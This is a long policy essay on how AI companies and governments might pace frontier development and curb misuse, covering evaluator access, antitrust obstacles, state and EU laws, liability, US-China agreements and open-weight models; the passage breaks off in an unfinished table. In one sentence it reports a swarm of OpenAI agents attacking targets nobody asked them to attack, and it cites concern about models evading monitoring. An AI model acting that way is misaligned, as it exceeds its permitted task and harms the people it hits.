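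*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that employees of several companies signed in July, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which is the kind of evidence companies need in an assurance game.

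On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Three days later, Altman told Fortune that he expected the heads of the leading laboratories to work out a joint plan. Oreskovic (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that it wasn't clear whether the plan meant a complete stop or a slowdown, or how anyone would monitor it.

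In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees and would check the training process as well as finished models. This arrangement deals directly with verification, and Amodei compared it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

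Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also endorsed a slower pace. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Endorsing a slower pace committed the others to very little, but people can check whether a developer keeps a promise to give outside evaluators badges and laptops.

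On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

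By November, Amodei reported, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Outside checks can still leave rivals and the public with little information. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up, but Brinsa (2026) complained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. A company has good reasons to hide its methods, but rivals deciding whether to hold back then have to trust the evaluator.

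On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage of training in which it learns from a huge collection of writing. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N points in a text, then

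loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. At 50% the perplexity is 2, so a lower figure means a better model. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though he admitted that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

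Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to collaborate, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

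Kaplan also warned that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. He would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

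| Proposal | Endorsements | Action by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pause | Anthropic expects to join if others verifiably do | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Internal controls and outside audits | Six companies signed the White House accord | Companies signed, with no legal duty to comply |
| Common limits on capability | OpenAI proposed them, and Anthropic offered to help design the measures | Both companies published their loss figures |

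The companies have made some progress on verification. They have not announced a common trigger, a penalty for cheating, or a joint decision to delay any model.

### How much of this would prevent misuse?

Most of these proposals are about AI that improves itself or escapes human control. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers of AI, but his two reasons in September for slowing down were recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Some signatories of the July statement mentioned misuse. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected new models every couple of weeks to make the consequences of misuse significantly worse, and worried that efforts to reduce the danger might not keep up.

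A slower pace would give people more time to prepare, but companies outside the agreement limit how much. A pause can delay misuse by at most its own length or the time the best outsider needs to catch up, whichever is shorter. With open-weight models about six months behind, a one-year pause may delay misuse no longer than a six-month pause. It would delay misuse longer if the outsiders depend on copying the leaders, since they would then slow down too.

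A pause in development could leave defenders worse off. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about seven months before an open-weight model matched it, and software makers used the time to fix flaws. If the American companies had paused before building such a model while Moonshot AI carried on, defenders and attackers might have got the capability at about the same time. To prevent this kind of misuse, developers should probably agree instead to delay general release and give defenders early access.

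Perplexity is also a poor guide to misuse. Two models can have the same perplexity even if one refuses every request for help with an attack and the other refuses none. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning also applies here, because a model can pick up dangerous skills at that stage. Alaga and Schuett's older scheme suits misuse better, since its trigger is a dangerous capability and it restricts access to models already on sale.

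Three other kinds of cooperation target misuse directly: sharing information about threats, setting common minimum safeguards, and screening customers.

Information sharing helps because a fraudster banned by one company can open an account with another. Suppose he uses five hosted models, and each company has an independent 40% chance of spotting him. The chance that all five spot him is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If any company that spots him gives the others enough information to recognise him, he keeps his accounts only if all five miss him, so the chance of shutting him out rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. At least among the companies that share, this can turn detection from a weakest-link problem into what Hirshleifer calls a "best-shot" problem, in which the largest single contribution determines the result.

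The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. An early warning from one company lets the others fix a shared weakness before attackers exploit it. But the makers of the leading Chinese open-weight models didn't sign the agreement. Companies also have to avoid sharing the private conversations of customers who turn out to be innocent.

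If developers agree on minimum safeguards, the easiest model to misuse becomes more expensive to misuse. In the earlier example, misusing three capable models cost an attacker $500, $800 and $5,000. An agreed minimum of $2,000 would quadruple the attacker's lowest cost, with no change to the $5,000 model. The gain would disappear if one developer outside the agreement offered a capable model that cost $500 to misuse. The White House accord could be the start of a shared minimum because its internal controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. But it requires companies to monitor those risks without setting a level of protection they must reach.

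Screening customers is easier if competitors do it too, because a company that is alone in asking for identity documents may lose honest customers who dislike the paperwork. Firms that make DNA to order faced this problem earlier. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both their customers and the sequences they order. The members came to account for roughly 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which makes dangerous orders harder to place, but a determined buyer can still try companies outside the consortium.

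### Why an agreement to delay products may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal without weighing these effects, however good the motive. If two developers agree not to sell their new models for six months, customers have fewer products to choose from, and a court might decide that the law was meant to stop such agreements.

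Companies have used such agreements against the public before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without a trial. An agreement to delay a dangerous AI model takes much the same form, although its purpose is to protect outsiders rather than to save the companies the cost of protecting them.

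Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applied the law to Alaga and Schuett's four versions:

- Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because each company decides alone and there is no agreement to attack.
- A pausing agreement carries the most, because a court may treat it as a plain restriction of output.
- A mutual auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.
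- A pause required by law largely avoids the problem, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

Alaga and Schuett thought separate contracts with a third party would avoid the difficulty, but stressed that they weren't antitrust experts. Felstead's caution seems justified. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers to raise the price of e-books, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

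Felstead also noticed a conflict between antitrust law and effective pausing. The commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

A safety justification may not protect developers from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from them. But the companies would still risk years of litigation, and American antitrust law triples damages, so if customers proved that a pause had cost them $1 billion,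 the companies would owe them $3 billion.

The cooperation that targets misuse most directly faces fewer obstacles. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress passed a temporary law that explicitly protected it. Screening customers needs more care, because companies that jointly decide to refuse a particular customer may be organising a boycott, which can also be illegal. It is safer for companies to share warnings about a customer and for each to decide separately how to respond.

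### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Some members of Congress want to remove the legal doubt. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in mid-September that senators had tried to do this through a defense bill. Days earlier, Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have also backed a bill on the question.

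Anti-monopoly writers suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to hold safety talks without one. A broad exemption would be open to abuse. Leading companies could use it to adopt safeguards that only they can afford, or to delay a cheaper product that threatens their profits. Open-weight models are the obvious target because they are a real source of misuse and also compete strongly on price.

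Another view is that existing antitrust law is adequate. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles can already distinguish genuine, narrowly designed safety cooperation from collusion. This view has some merit. Courts ordinarily condemn limits on output, as the Supreme Court noted in a 1984 case about limits on televised college football. The Court judged those limits under the rule of reason because teams have to cooperate to have a league at all, although the colleges still lost. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

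Neither advance approval from the Justice Department nor new guidelines would bind state attorneys general or customers who sue. The department and the FTC have been considering new guidelines since they withdrew the old ones in December 2024. So existing law is probably adequate for sharing information about threats, and perhaps for common testing, but a binding agreement to delay products needs an act of Congress to be legally safe. Felstead wants any protection to be narrow, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. A sensible law might cover only time-limited delays that an independent evaluator has found necessary, and bar developers from discussing prices or customers.

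The Trump administration objects to slowing down at all because it doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. Trump has resisted new safety rules and told AI companies to police themselves.

### Could the laboratories just slow down?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has challenged the laboratories to slow down voluntarily. Antitrust law is a weak excuse for not doing so, because it doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, without an agreement with competitors. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI can act on safety now, without a new law or special protection from antitrust suits.

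But refusing Sacks's challenge wouldn't prove that the companies are insincere. In the earlier assurance game with h at 6, a company that prefers everyone to hold back still releases its model unless it is more than 75% sure that its rival will hold back. A company in a deadlock, which merely enjoys a reputation for caution, would refuse too. Irving's experiment, in which the leader stops for a while to see who follows, would reveal more about both the leader and its rivals, but the leader would lose some of its advantage.

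That advantage is worth a great deal. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus described how Anthropic could reach a stock-market value of more than $2 trillion, and warned investors that the company's technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. OpenAI said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. The delay removes one reason to hurry, but private investors also expect growth.

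The administration gives up nothing by issuing Sacks's challenge. If one laboratory accepted it, the government's policy of pressing ahead would encourage the others to overtake it, and the laboratory would lose its lead without slowing the industry much. For misuse, a better test of a company's sincerity is whether it screens its customers, warns its competitors about the people it bans, and pays for safeguards that rivals lack. It can do all of this without slowing its research, and most of it without anyone else's agreement.

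## Can governments take away the advantage of going ahead?

A company that pays for strong safeguards has to compete with others that save the money. Governments can reduce that disadvantage by putting every competitor under the same rule, making developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, or limiting who can build the most capable models.

A government rule that binds competing companies can work where an agreement between them would fail, because they have to follow it even if they would all rather release. The penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule, which was as much as $400 million in the earlier payoff example. The rule also has to cover the developer with the weakest safeguards.

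Limiting who can build the technology eases the weakest-link problem because fewer developers' safeguards have to hold. If each developer's safeguards have an independent 0.9 probability of holding, cutting the number of capable developers from ten to three raises the chance that they all hold from 35% to 73%. The limit would also give those three companies a great deal of power over prices and research, and perhaps over the government that licensed them.

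### What the state laws require

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law written specifically for frontier AI. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report serious incidents, and respect whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must also implement protocols against catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law therefore requires more than disclosure, although each company writes its own protocol.

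New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, but it sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A company that doesn't install strong filters breaks the law if it promised them, but probably not if it only promised to "consider" them, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

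A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the framework already lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, doing so would seem to count as compliance.

The Act covers only a small part of misuse. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Ordinary fraud and harassment fall outside this definition. A $2 billion attack on a bank apparently does too, if a human hacker directs the model at every step.

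One exception in the definition deals sensibly with the excuse that others will do it anyway. Dangerous information doesn't count if people can already get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a library book that contains the same facts, but not a competitor's chatbot that provides them. This prevents rivals from using one another's models to justify increasing the risk.

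The fines are very small for the companies they cover. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and a developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The fine is therefore less than 18 hours' revenue for any large developer, and about ten minutes' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion a year. For later violations, the maximum rises to $3 million each. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original version allowed $10 million and $30 million. Even those fines would have been far too small to outweigh a gain of $400 million. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fines do.

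The revenue threshold also exempts smaller developers from some safety duties, though they may be the weakest link. A start-up that earns $50 million and publishes a highly capable open-weight model doesn't need a safety framework, although it must report serious incidents and tell the public a few basic facts about the model. The California Legislature used the same threshold in *California SB 53* (2025), but conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

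Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. They make it harder for developers to break their promises unnoticed, but they don't strengthen weak promises.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which under the accompanying Code of Practice include help with weapons and hacking. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which might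 change its decision about whether to go ahead.

| Rule | Safeguards against misuse | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Required, but the company chooses them | Incident reports to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Required, but the company chooses them | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Broadly similar to the other two states | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
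| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required, and strong enough to make the risk acceptable | The Commission can demand information and order a model off the market |

European companies and regulators still have to decide which risks are acceptable, and each developer proposes its own answer first. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. But if the Commission orders a company to withdraw an open-weight model, people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies.

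### Making developers pay for misuse

A fixed fine stays the same however much damage a model does. If victims can sue the developer, it pays more when its model enables more harm, and victims get compensation they could rarely collect from a criminal in another country.

Liability could also fall most heavily on the developer whose safeguards matter most. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks, each costing the victims $5 million, and use the most careless company's model in 80 of them. If courts held developers responsible for every attack that reasonable safeguards would have stopped, that company could owe up to $400 million and its competitors together up to $100 million. The company could reduce what it owed by improving its safeguards, even if the attackers then switched to a rival, because the rival would pay for those attacks.

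Liability is hard to prove. Victims often don't know which model an attacker used, and the developer of an open-weight model has no records of how others use it. Even if victims can identify the model, the developer may argue that several others would have worked just as well. A liability statute should probably rule out that defense.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered the claims of women injured by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and the women couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Dividing liability this way would work badly for AI misuse, because attackers don't choose models as ordinary customers do. The developer of a popular, well-guarded model would pay most of the damages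 for attacks carried out with an obscure, unguarded one.

Courts also hesitate to hold a company liable for a crime that someone else chose to commit. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers over cartel violence. Congress had given gun makers special protection from such lawsuits in 2005, and Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they aided illegal sales. AI developers have no such protection, but they may ask for it.

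Recent AI cases have mostly concerned harm to the user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, treating the chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. The companies later settled. A lawsuit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is closer to misuse. The family of a wounded child sued OpenAI in 2026 for not alerting the police when it banned the attacker's account months before the shooting.

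The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by professionals who use AI, if the developers publish certain information about their models.

The European Union has gone further with a directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and it doesn't let a manufacturer reduce its liability for a defect by showing that someone else's act also contributed to the damage. This could help a victim of misuse who can prove that weak safeguards made a model defective. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some of the models that are easiest to misuse.

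Amodei wants both regulation and liability. He argues that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect them from being sued (quoted with approval in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The RAISE Act leaves existing liability in place but doesn't let victims sue for violations of the Act itself. Liability alone is especially weak against the largest disasters. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most 1% of it, so once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, the threat of a larger bill adds no deterrence.

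### What Washington is doing

President Trump responded to the September 2026 calls for a slower pace by posting repeatedly on Truth Social about who would win the AI race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought his instincts were right. The accord that six companies signed at the White House later that month has no legal force, but it may be a step towards binding rules. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories did not rule out legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

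The administration has also tried to stop the states from acting. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws. A federal law that replaced the states' rules could put every American developer under the same standard, but if that standard were low, the law would remove stricter state rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

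The US government can act quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that officials cited national security without explaining the danger. The power to issue such orders needs clear limits, because officials could use it against a company they dislike.

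Several proposals would give the government a more regular role. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deploying them. Developers that broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day, while New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in total.

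Anthropic proposed a similar system in June 2026. Amodei compared it to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models above a computing-power threshold for help with hacking and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could worsen those dangers. The government could then block or reverse a release. In November Amodei said a federal law should also include embedded evaluators and limits on speed.

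A testing law of this kind would meet the standard that the state laws do not, because no company could gain customers by skipping the tests. But a threshold based on computing power might exempt a smaller model that has learned dangerous skills from a larger one's answers. Developers can reverse a release only for hosted models, so an open-weight model would have to pass its tests before anyone could download it.

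Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he objects to letting Amodei design the rules, because Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. A law that froze companies in their current positions would benefit the one in the lead. This objection is a good reason for Congress to write the tests itself and not let any one company choose them, but it doesn't justify having no tests.

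Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### The argument about China

American law can't bind a developer in Beijing, so opponents of regulation often argue that regulation would only help China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to make them stop. By September he favoured slowing down, but only by as much as the democracies' lead allows. His reason, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), was that Chinese projects that got ahead would take risks that American companies are avoiding and, even if nothing went wrong, could "militarily dominate democracies".

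Amodei's limit allows more than it may seem to. If the leader has a lead of L months and slows to a fraction f of its former speed while its rival carries on as before, the lead lasts

T = L/(1 − f)

months. With a seven-month lead, a complete stop uses it up in seven months, half speed in 14 and three-quarters speed in 28. If a rival that copies the leader drops to three-quarters speed when the leader drops to half, the lead again lasts 28 months.

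The length of the lead depends on what one measures. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander starts from an American advantage of ten to one in computing power and estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would reduce it by 1% or 2%, to about 9.8 to one. Anthropic, which is much more worried about China, also thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Yet the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking in British tests, so the American lead in computing power hasn't kept dangerous abilities out of Chinese models for long. Computing power may give the United States a larger advantage in how many copies of a model it can run.

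Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei hasn't shown that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories, energy and engineers to turn it into military power. He also finds it odd to warn that AI may escape human control and then assume it will obey whichever government builds it. An overwhelming American lead could itself be dangerous, since China might attack Taiwan or American companies before the advantage became permanent.

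Whoever is right about military power, the China argument is a poor reason to avoid safeguards against misuse. A company that has to check its customers' identities, filter dangerous requests or give software makers early access to a hacking model can still build models as fast as before, and its government can still use them. The company may lose some sales, which pay for research, but that would hold it back much less than a limit on training would. The argument is much stronger against rules that stop companies from building models.

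China also regulates AI more than talk of a race suggests. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published a framework that listed help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI. But the framework is voluntary, and the 2023 rules cover only models that companies offer to the public in China. Neither stopped Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro with weak safeguards.

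### What China and the United States might agree on

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about agreements between countries. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* he warns against assuming that governments will never try hard to restrain AI, since political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution, still saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Three months later, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

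Amodei has suggested a ladder of agreements, which ABC News described in September.

| Agreement | Effect on misuse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons or letting users do so | Direct, but only for the uses on the list | Deciding what counts as enough protection |
| Test models before release for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons | Direct and broader | Agreeing on tests, and on who may block a release |
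| Limit the speed at which AI improves itself | Mostly indirect, by giving defenders time | Seeing what happens inside the other country's laboratories |

He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. But the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images can also show where a data centre is, but not whether its computers are training a more capable model or answering customers' questions.

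The United States and China could probably start most easily with misuse by criminals and terrorists, because neither government loses a military advantage by preventing it. An engineered disease would kill people in both countries, whichever country's model had helped to make it. In 2004 both governments voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An agreement on AI could extend the same duty to models that give such groups expert help.

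Hacking is harder to agree on, because both governments do it themselves. A government might also tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. Propaganda is harder still, since states were behind many of the campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026. An agreement would therefore have to begin with a fairly short list of misuses.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, shows the risk of relying on promises that nobody can check. It has no inspectors. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch determined cheats but might expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research.

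An agreement against misuse by the public would be easier to check, because it concerns models the public can use. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published its parameters, and anyone could test the model after that. Chinese testers could do the same with an American model. Neither side would have to open its military laboratories, since the agreement wouldn't cover what governments do in secret. Testers would have to keep testing, because they could miss weaknesses and a company could weaken a hosted model's safeguards after the tests.

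### Chips and open-weight models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its policy has wavered, and in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful chips, the H200, in return for a share of the revenue. Amodei wants tighter controls and supports three bills in Congress, which Mowshowitz identifies as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Together, the bills would press allies to restrict exports of chip-making equipment, let Congress block chip sales, and help officials find out where exported chips end up.

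These controls can give defenders more time. If a Chinese developer would normally match an American model in six months, and a shortage of chips slows its work by a fifth, it needs seven and a half months, or about six weeks more. But a shortage of chips doesn't make a company add safeguards, and once the company publishes a model, an attacker can run it on computers anywhere. Chip controls also do little to stop a company from training on a better model's answers, beyond slowing the training.

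Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. This may be harder than he suggests, because China regards the controls as an attempt to hold it back and could refuse to talk until they end. The United States could offer to relax them in return for tests that both sides can check, but it would then give up some of the lead that Amodei thinks makes caution possible.

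Governments could instead restrict the open-weight models themselves. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record, they called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

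Those measures might protect the government from hidden flaws in foreign software, or from depending on a hostile country. They would hardly affect misuse, because someone using AI for fraud doesn't need a federal contract. Better American open-weight models would give honest companies a safer alternative, but they would also give attackers another model that nobody can monitor or recall.

A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would do more, if it could apply to the companies that publish them. An American ban wouldn't apply to Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It would stop American companies from competing with them, which might leave researchers and small businesses more dependent on Chinese models. Criminals could easily ignore a ban on downloading foreign models, while hospitals and security teams that obeyed it would lose useful tools.

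The United States has tried to contain software before. For much of the 1990s, it treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code in a book, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. Foreign companies sold encryption that American companies couldn't export, and the government largely gave up the controls in 2000. A frontier model is too large to print, and training one costs vastly more than writing PGP did, so fewer people can supply a substitute. But once a model's parameters are online, they are as hard to recall as PGP's code was.

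The case against restrictions is weakest for a model that would be the first of its kind to be freely available. A government could require the developer to let independent testers examine the model before publication, and to wait while software makers fix the flaws the model finds. Z.ai accepted a two-week delay of this kind for GLM-5.3, though no law required it. Requiring such delays of every developer would remove the fear of losing users to a rival that publishes sooner, but only if both China and the United States did so.

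A government can act alone to regulate companies that rent out computing power or host open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware. These companies could check who their customers are, monitor for attacks and close accounts, much as a developer does with its own hosted model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. An attacker with enough computers of his own would escape such checks, and others would look for a host in a country without them. But some amateurs would probably give up, and the police could use records from hosts that kept them to investigate attacks.

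## What limits misuse once the capability has spread?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, broadly takes the view that withholding models, agreeing to pause and passing laws can only postpone the day when anyone can use a dangerous capability. She writes that the most advanced model costs more to train every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford one. But the cost of reproducing any fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, keeps falling. For example, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), training GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing power in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

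Controls on a given AI capability would therefore have to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land was a suspect because soil naturally contains a little. She would rather treat the gap between the most advanced models and the freely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

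Bernardi and colleagues sort these preparations by the point at which they interrupt the harm. If a fraudster uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, the company can make the attempt harder by keeping employees' contact details off the internet. It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage, for instance by storing false documents among the real ones beforehand so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen. These defences work whichever model the fraudster uses, so they don't depend on every developer being careful.

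### What a delay is worth

Imagine that software makers fix half of their remaining flaws every two months. After a lead time of t months, the share they have fixed is

1 − (1/2)^(t/2),

which is 50% after two months and 87.5% after six. The table also shows what happens if they work twice as fast, or start two months late.

| Lead time | Half fixed every 2 months | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every 2 months, after a 2-month late start |
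|---|---|---|---|
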